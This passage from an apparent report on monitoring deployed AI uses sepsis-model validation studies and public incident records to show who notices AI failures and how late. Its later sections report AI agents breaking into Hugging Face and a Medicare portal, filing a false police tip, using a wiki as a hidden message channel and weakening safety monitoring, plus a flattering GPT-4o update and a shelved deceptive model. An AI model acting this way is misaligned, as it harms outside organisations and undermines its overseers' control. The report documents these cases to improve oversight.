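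Correct answers to check outputs against are also scarce, according to the workshops and papers. This limits every method except labelled samples. Hospitals usually learn within days whether a patient developed the condition a model was predicting, so the best evidence on deployed models comes from medicine.

### Epic's sepsis model, checked against outcomes

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic's patient-record software had 42% of the American acute-care market in 2024, according to TechTarget.

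The best-known check on the model is out of date because it tested the first version. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan compared that version's scores with what happened to patients and found that it missed two-thirds of those with sepsis.

Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise. Billing codes also don't record the hour when sepsis began, so they cannot show whether a warning came in time.

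The first version also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Such a model can give a high score because a doctor has already started treatment, so the prediction looks good but gives the doctor no new information. A later study of more than 800,000 patient visits at nine hospitals found that the model's performance also varied between hospitals, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

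Epic released a revised model in 2022, which dealt with these criticisms and let each hospital tune it on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. All four had tuned the model and were using its alerts. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. The AUROC at the four systems was 0.82 to 0.92, so this time the results supported the vendor's main figure.

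To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the score at which alerts would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Median warning before sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
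| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

A hospital that relied on AUROC alone would have been misled about most aspects of the alert's performance. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its flags were correct than in Oregon, because sepsis was less common among its patients. Even at the best site, about three-quarters of flagged patients did not develop sepsis. The right alert threshold also differed greatly between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

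The figures also leave out some of the patients whose sepsis is hardest to detect early. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available yet, and excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the hospital's detection rate from 60% to about 42%. The exclusion is defensible because few of those patients could have had an early warning from any model, but a buyer needs to know about it before deciding how many nurses will still have to look for sepsis themselves.

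The revised version of the model did well at providing information staff didn't already have. When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before staff first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. For the patients the model flagged correctly, its median lead over staff ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

The old model kept running silently, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients. The revised model performed better at every site. The original's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites. Yet Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations still used the original, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new one.

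Most hospitals also have no published check of their own. TechTarget describes a review by researchers at Northwell Health, a New York health system, that looked for outside tests of any of Epic's prediction tools from January 2018 to August 2025. The review included 22 studies at 34 sites.

One weakness in the new study is that doctors saw the alerts while it was running. Its definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics as well as organ damage. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, which makes the patient more likely to meet the definition and the alert more likely to count as correct. Sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels after the new model was introduced, so any such effect was probably small.

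### Counting patients or counting alerts

A study at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals near Boston, avoided that weakness because the model was running silently. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) examined 31,951 hospital stays. They measured the performance of the general version of Epic's revised model, without local tuning, in two ways.

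The usual method evaluates the model once per hospital stay. It uses the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who did not develop sepsis, the highest score of the whole stay. The other method evaluates the model every hour by taking its highest score in the past two hours and checking whether sepsis began in the next eight.

| | Judged once per stay | Judged every hour |
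|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each correct one | 6 | 24 |

Judging each stay only once makes the model look better, because it ignores false alerts that a patient set off days before developing sepsis. Patients without sepsis also had little time to set off a false alert, since they typically stayed less than five hours, compared with almost seven days for those with sepsis. Nurses receive alerts one at a time, so the hourly figures are closer to what they would experience.

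Wong and colleagues found a smaller gap between the two methods. When they judged each score by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, the AUROC was 0.75 to 0.85. Local tuning may account for part of the difference from the Tufts results, and the studies also handled time differently. But both studies found that very few individual alerts were correct.

They differ more on the remedy. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to silence repeat alerts, for instance for eight hours after the first one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the hourly AUROC fell to 0.53, almost no better than chance, probably because early false alerts silenced later, correct ones. Silencing reduces interruptions, so a hospital may still want it, but the hospital should first run the rule on its own past data and count the warnings it would lose.

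The same problem exists outside medicine. Suppose a monitor checks the insurer's conversations for signs of fraud, giving each conversation a new score after every message. A vendor could count a fraud as detected if any of ten scores crossed the limit, then report the share of fraudulent conversations it caught. The fraud team would have to deal with every alert. The insurer should ask how many alerts staff will receive each day and what share of them will be correct.

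Results also depend on how the outcome is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* tested a locally trained model at a health system in the north-eastern United States. The model's accuracy, the share of its alerts that were correct and how early it warned all varied substantially with the definition of sepsis. Similarly, an insurer could define a wrong refusal as one the customer complained about, one overturned on appeal, or one a second handler disagreed with. A vendor and a buyer that use different definitions can honestly report very different error rates for the same agent.

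Local checks sometimes confirm that a model works well at a new site. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested a sepsis model from Duke Health at emergency departments run by a different organisation, Summa Health. Its AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 across four sites. A result like this gives a buyer reason to spend the monitoring budget on other checks, such as whether staff respond to the alerts.

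### Does monitoring prevent harm?

For predictive models, the sepsis studies are good evidence that comparing a deployed model's predictions with actual outcomes reveals problems that are not visible in a vendor's summary figure. But these were research projects that took months of specialists' time, and they do not show that an automatic drift monitor would have found the same problems. Epic's first model had a weak definition of its outcome from the start, so a tool that checked for changes in its inputs or scores could have run for years without detecting a problem.

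The evidence for systems built on language models is much thinner. Of the 50 sources on generative AI in the Monash review, 46 are outside the academic literature, and 33 of those are product websites. The silent run of LLM agents that searched doctors' notes for side effects is one of the few published checks against correct answers in live use, and it found a large drop in performance. Bajaj cites a study of agents by Pandey in which no standard measure detected more than two of seven kinds of failure. In one case, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the variety of the outputs fell to less than a sixth of its earlier level. An insurer's accuracy score might stay similarly steady if its agent started giving every customer the same stock reply.

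A monitor that detects failures well may still not prevent much harm, and before-and-after figures can rarely show whether it does. Suppose wrong payments fall from 50 a month to 30 after an insurer installs a monitor. The vendor may have improved the model in the same weeks, or the insurer may have bought the monitor after an unusually bad month, in which case errors would probably have fallen anyway. Comparing companies with and without monitors is no more reliable, because careful companies are more likely both to buy a monitor and to test well.

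Counting catches doesn't solve the problem either, since some of the failures would have come to light in time without the monitor. In the earlier example, the monitor raised 2,440 alerts a month, of which 450 were real failures. Suppose the insurer sends a random half of the alerts to handlers and only records the rest, so that each half contains about 225 real failures. If customers or later checks correct half of the recorded failures before they do damage, about 112 cause harm. In the half sent to handlers, the handlers wrongly approve a fifth of the failures, or 45, and about 22 of these cause harm. The monitor's log would show 225 catches for that half, but the monitor would have prevented harm in only about 90 cases (112 minus 22).

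These proportions are invented, but Penda's clinics used the same design when they showed alerts to some clinicians and hid them from others. The results can be sobering, as in the Zurich trial of reminder calls.

The insurer could ignore half of its minor alerts for a month, such as those about replies that quote the wrong opening hours, but it could not reasonably do this with alerts about large payments or leaked medical details. For these serious alerts, it could switch the monitor on for one type of claim at a time, in random order, and compare the claims that have it with those that don't yet. It has to plan this before the monitor goes live, because once the monitor covers every claim, there are no unmonitored claims left for comparison.

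## Incident records and case reports: who noticed the failure

Records of real incidents show who noticed a failure, how late, and which checks it had already passed, whereas a controlled test shows what a monitor might catch. The largest published collection on generative AI comes from Microsoft. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of incidents in services such as Azure OpenAI, which gives companies access to GPT models. The incidents date from June 2020 to February 2024, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

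### Microsoft's cloud incidents

| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported, not monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Share of monitor-detected incidents that were false alarms | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Share of people's reports that were false alarms | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 monitor-detected incidents | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to contain an incident (in undisclosed units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

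Removing the false alarms barely changes the first row, which becomes about 39% against 14%. Microsoft's own engineers reported some of the incidents, so the 38.3% is not the share that customers found first.

Much of the gap may reflect how new the services were. Almost half (45.9%) were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of service.

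The 11% is a share of alerts, not of good cases, and it is much lower than the 82% in the insurer's example. Microsoft's monitors don't evaluate single replies. One, for instance, opened an incident when more than 4% of calls to a service failed within an hour. When such a monitor raises an alert, something has usually broken.

Chen, Yan and colleagues also studied a smaller set of high-severity incidents in detail. About half (49.8%) involved slow or failing services, 35.7% involved failed deployments, and 14.5% involved invalid outputs, either poor answers (10.7%) or malfunctioning content filters (3.8%). Invalid outputs are the failures an insurer would worry about most, and users often reported them because the service had returned a result without signalling an error.

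Engineers ended 15.2% of the high-severity incidents by rolling back to an earlier version and only 7.6% by changing code, although code bugs had caused 21.5%. Repairing code takes time, and engineers on call want the service back quickly.

A newer Microsoft study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), examined 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 on a platform that runs language, vision and speech models. Automatic checks detected 115 of them (74%) before a customer reported them. This study and the earlier one cover different services and different mixes of failure, so the better result does not show that monitoring had improved since 2024. In 74% of the newer incidents, the platform returned a general server error, which software can easily count. Only about five of the 156 involved invalid outputs.

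Even so, in May 2025, a quarter of the incidents took about 49 hours or more to contain. The insurer's agent would handle around 6,800 cases in 49 hours.

### Updates that passed their tests

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before release: tests on stored questions, safety tests, hands-on trials by experts, and a live comparison with a small number of users. None of the release tests specifically measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in the live comparison liked it, and OpenAI released the update.

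The live comparison was a poor way to find this fault. It relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had trained the update partly on the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to please users would do well in the comparison whether or not its answers were good.

The release began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had alerted OpenAI to a problem that the tests had missed. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

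OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the measured results look good. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. A company whose staff relied on ChatGPT would have had no reason to retest it that week.

Anthropic took longer to find a decline in the quality of its Claude models in 2025. McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the decline to three infrastructure bugs, the first of which appeared on 5 August. Users started complaining early that month. Anthropic says the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, so it began investigating only in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent. Engineers finished the fixes between 2 and 18 September. In the worst hour, 16% of requests to Claude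 Sonnet 4 were affected, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

The insurer would have the same difficulty with complaints. If it normally receives 100 a month, chance alone can move the count by about 20 in either direction, so a rise of 15% would look ordinary. Random sampling can also miss an intermittent fault. In an hour as bad as Anthropic's worst, the fault would affect about 22 of the agent's 139 cases, and a 1% sample would have an 80% chance of including none of them.

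Anthropic responded with several changes, including a test for unexpected characters in Claude's output. Six months later, the quality of its programming agent, Claude Code, declined for unrelated reasons, and again users noticed first. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three separate changes, of which only the first two overlapped:

| Change | In effect (2026) | What Anthropic's checks had shown |
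|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to make the agent faster | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse results, much less delay |
| A memory-saving feature whose bug kept discarding the agent's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | No problem in code reviews, automated tests or use by staff |
| An instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | No problem in several weeks of testing |

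More testing would not have prevented all three. Anthropic's tests had found the drawback of the first change, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. The second was the hardest to find because it affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. For the third, a broader set of tests revealed a 3% drop in one measure, but Anthropic ran it only after users had complained.

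Anthropic credits the users who sent reports or posted examples that its engineers could reproduce. One outside user had audited 6,852 session files, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026). A buyer that keeps its own logs can produce the same kind of evidence, which is much more useful to a vendor than a complaint that the agent seems worse.

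But the buyer's logs need to cover more than the model's name. The underlying models and the direct service that developers use did not change during the decline, so a buyer that recorded only the model version would have found nothing in its logs to explain it. Anthropic now plans to run broad tests on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and to release more gradually any change that might reduce quality.

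### A refund and a report

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. It replied that travellers who had already flown could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. The reply linked to a page on the site that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, applied for a partial refund and learned from staff that the airline did not allow it.

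*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, records that Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of its chatbot's reply in February 2023, almost three months after receiving it. An employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline still did not pay, and later argued that it was not liable for information the chatbot gave.

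The tribunal rejected this argument. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The link to the correct page did not excuse the airline, because the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

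Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it used, so the chatbot may have followed a script rather than used a language model. A small-claims decision in one Canadian province also does not settle the law elsewhere. But the failure is the same as an invented policy term at the insurer, and the customer found it. When one such complaint proves correct, the insurer should search its logs for every other customer who received the same statement.

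An outsider also caught the mistakes in a report that Deloitte wrote for the Australian government with some help from AI. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that the firm would refund part of its A$440,000 fee because the report contained invented references. An academic noticed them after the government published the report, so both the consultants and the client had missed them. Someone can look up every reference in a document like this before the client accepts it, so sampling is unnecessary. A contract for written work could make that check a condition of payment.

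### Agents in other organisations' systems

Agents can also harm organisations that never bought them. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). According to Paubox's *OpenAI says its AI agent drove Hugging Face breach*, the agents reached some internal datasets and several service credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

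Hugging Face, the victim, says it discovered the breach through its own AI-assisted detection, as Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?* reports. When it tried to analyse the attack, leading American models declined the task because of their safeguards, so it used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, instead. An insurer should find out before an attack whether the model it plans to use for an investigation will accept the work.

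The Australian government learned of a similar breach much later. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

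OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after searching billions of past runs. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia at an address for security tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email about 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

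Of the 88 days between the breach and its confirmation, OpenAI took up to 54 to notice the breach and another 29 to tell anyone at the agency, which then took five to read and check the message. A contract term requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened only the 29-day delay. It would also have protected only customers, and the agency was not one. Better monitoring by OpenAI or the agency could have shortened the first delay, which was the longest.

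The harm seems to have been limited. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records. In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government did not believe "at this stage" that the agent had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The delay still mattered because anyone else who found the portal's weakness could have exploited it in the meantime.

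A false police tip took almost as long to come to light. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police had been unaware of the tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that they found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

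An ordinary spam filter had kept the false tip from investigators, without anyone knowing that an AI system had written it. The filter limited the damage but did nothing to stop the model from sending more tips. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The company is changing how it trains its models and has suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations.

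### Searching old logs

OpenAI found the Medicare breach by going back through its records. A first search of this kind can miss a lot. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. A misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet, although Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation.

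Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed another set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Staff discovered these in August while collecting material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts (about 2%) more closely.

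The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is some evidence that the search works, but four known cases are a small test. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic could estimate the detection rate better by planting realistic incidents in the transcripts before searching them.

The first search is the more useful example for the insurer because its main fault was an incomplete list of places to look. Before searching for wrongly paid claims, the insurer should check that the number of cases in its logs matches the number in its payment system.

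Vendors sometimes delay reporting failures they already know about. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website as a message*, reports that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about agents that had taken over a German wiki site. In September, OpenAI said it would publish a framework for reporting such incidents, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026). ABC News reported that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had weakened its safety monitoring in two cases, which gives buyers another reason to keep independent logs.

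### Failures caught before release

Companies rarely publicise products they decide not to release, but OpenAI did in September 2026. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

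OpenAI overruled its testers' doubts in April 2025, but in 2026 it stopped a release because of bad test results. The 2026 decision fits its promise to let behaviour problems block a launch, though one decision cannot show that the new process works reliably, and commercial reasons may have played a part. It is also unknown how much harm the shelved model would have done.

Buyers also catch failures before release, usually with less publicity. Two such cases are public only because someone chose to write them up. City Developments closed the access-control gap in its chatbot before managers could use it, and the silent trial of the kidney model exposed the image-format fault before doctors relied on the scores.

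| Case | What failed to stop it | Who or what noticed | How long it took | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update, 2025 | Stored tests, safety tests, live comparison | OpenAI, partly through user feedback | 3 days | Return to the old version, new tests promised |
| Decline in Claude's answers, 2025 | Anthropic's routine checks | Users | About 3 weeks to an investigation, 6 to the last fix | Fixes, test for unexpected characters |
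| Decline in Claude Code, 2026 | Code reviews, automated tests, use by staff | Users | 4 to 34 days to undo each change | Broader tests, more gradual releases |
| Air Canada's chatbot, 2022 | Link to the correct policy | Customer | Almost 3 months to an admission | Airline planned to update the chatbot |
| Deloitte's report, 2025 | Checks by consultants and client | Academic | After publication | Partial refund |
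| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Limits on OpenAI's test | Hugging Face's AI-assisted detection | Before OpenAI announced its models' role | Joint investigation |
| Medicare portal breach, 2026 | Limits on the agent, portal security | OpenAI's search of past runs | Up to 54 days, then 29 more to notice | Portal repairs, government review |
| False police tip, 2026 | Limits on the agent | Anthropic (a spam filter had already blocked the tip) | 81 days to notice | New training, no live internet in internal evaluations |
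| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Nothing, since tests caught it | OpenAI's alignment tests | Before release | Release shelved |

### What the public record leaves out

Of the eight failures that got past the tests or limits meant to prevent them, automatic detection gave the first clear warning in only one, the Hugging Face break-in. One in eight is not a reliable estimate of how often monitors catch failures, because these are well-documented cases chosen to cover different kinds of failure, and the public record they come from is itself a very uneven sample.

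Suppose the insurer's agent writes 1,000 wrong replies in a year. Filters block 800 of them, handlers find 120 in their samples, customers complain about 30, and nobody notices the other 50. A newspaper reports one of the complaints. Someone who knew only the public record would think customers find all the failures and filters stop none. The record would also omit the 50 replies that caused harm without anyone noticing.

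Drama also affects which failures get reported. A false murder tip made national news even though it never reached an investigator. A claims agent that wrongly refused 1% of valid claims would do far more harm, but each refusal would look like an ordinary dispute.

Companies also decide much of what the public learns. Most of the accounts of faulty updates come from the providers that caused them, and outsiders can rarely check the explanations. A letter to OpenAI from the office of US Rep. Casar lists questions the company had left unanswered, including how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year and how many of those events it had disclosed to anyone. Without such totals, outsiders cannot tell whether a provider that publishes ten incidents has a worse record than one that publishes none, or is just more open.

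Incident databases have these problems too, along with some of their own. In the OECD's online AI incident monitor, *OpenAI Issues Urgent Security Update for Mac Apps After Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes how attackers compromised an outside programming tool that OpenAI used for its Mac applications. OpenAI found no breach of user data. The event qualified for inclusion because it could plausibly have led to harm, although no model had made a mistake. An AI system wrote the summary, and the page carries a notice that the information should not be treated as the OECD's official view.

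The number of entries in such a database is therefore a poor estimate of how often AI systems fail, and a poor guide to which vendor is safest. A year-on-year rise could come from more failures, more AI use, more press coverage or a broader definition. The entries are better used as ideas for tests. For example, Air Canada's chatbot gave a reply that didn't match the airline's policy, so the insurer could ask its own agent about a benefit that customers must claim before a deadline and check the reply against the policy.

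The insurer can also estimate how many failures its records miss by comparing the failures its checks find with those customers report. Suppose an overnight check finds 300 wrong replies in a month, after customers have received them. Customers separately complain about 40 wrong replies, 24 of which the check had found. The check found 60% of the failures that customers reported. If it found the same share of all failures, there were about 500 in total, and about 184 appear on neither list.

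This estimate assumes the two lists are independent, and they may not be. If customers and the check both tend to catch obvious errors, such as a wrong amount, the real total is higher than 500. The insurer must also compare the lists before it contacts customers about errors the check has found, since a letter could prompt complaints. The handlers' monthly random sample gives a second estimate that does not depend on who complains. If that estimate is 900 failures instead of 500, the insurer should look first at the kinds of error that both customers and the overnight check tend to miss.
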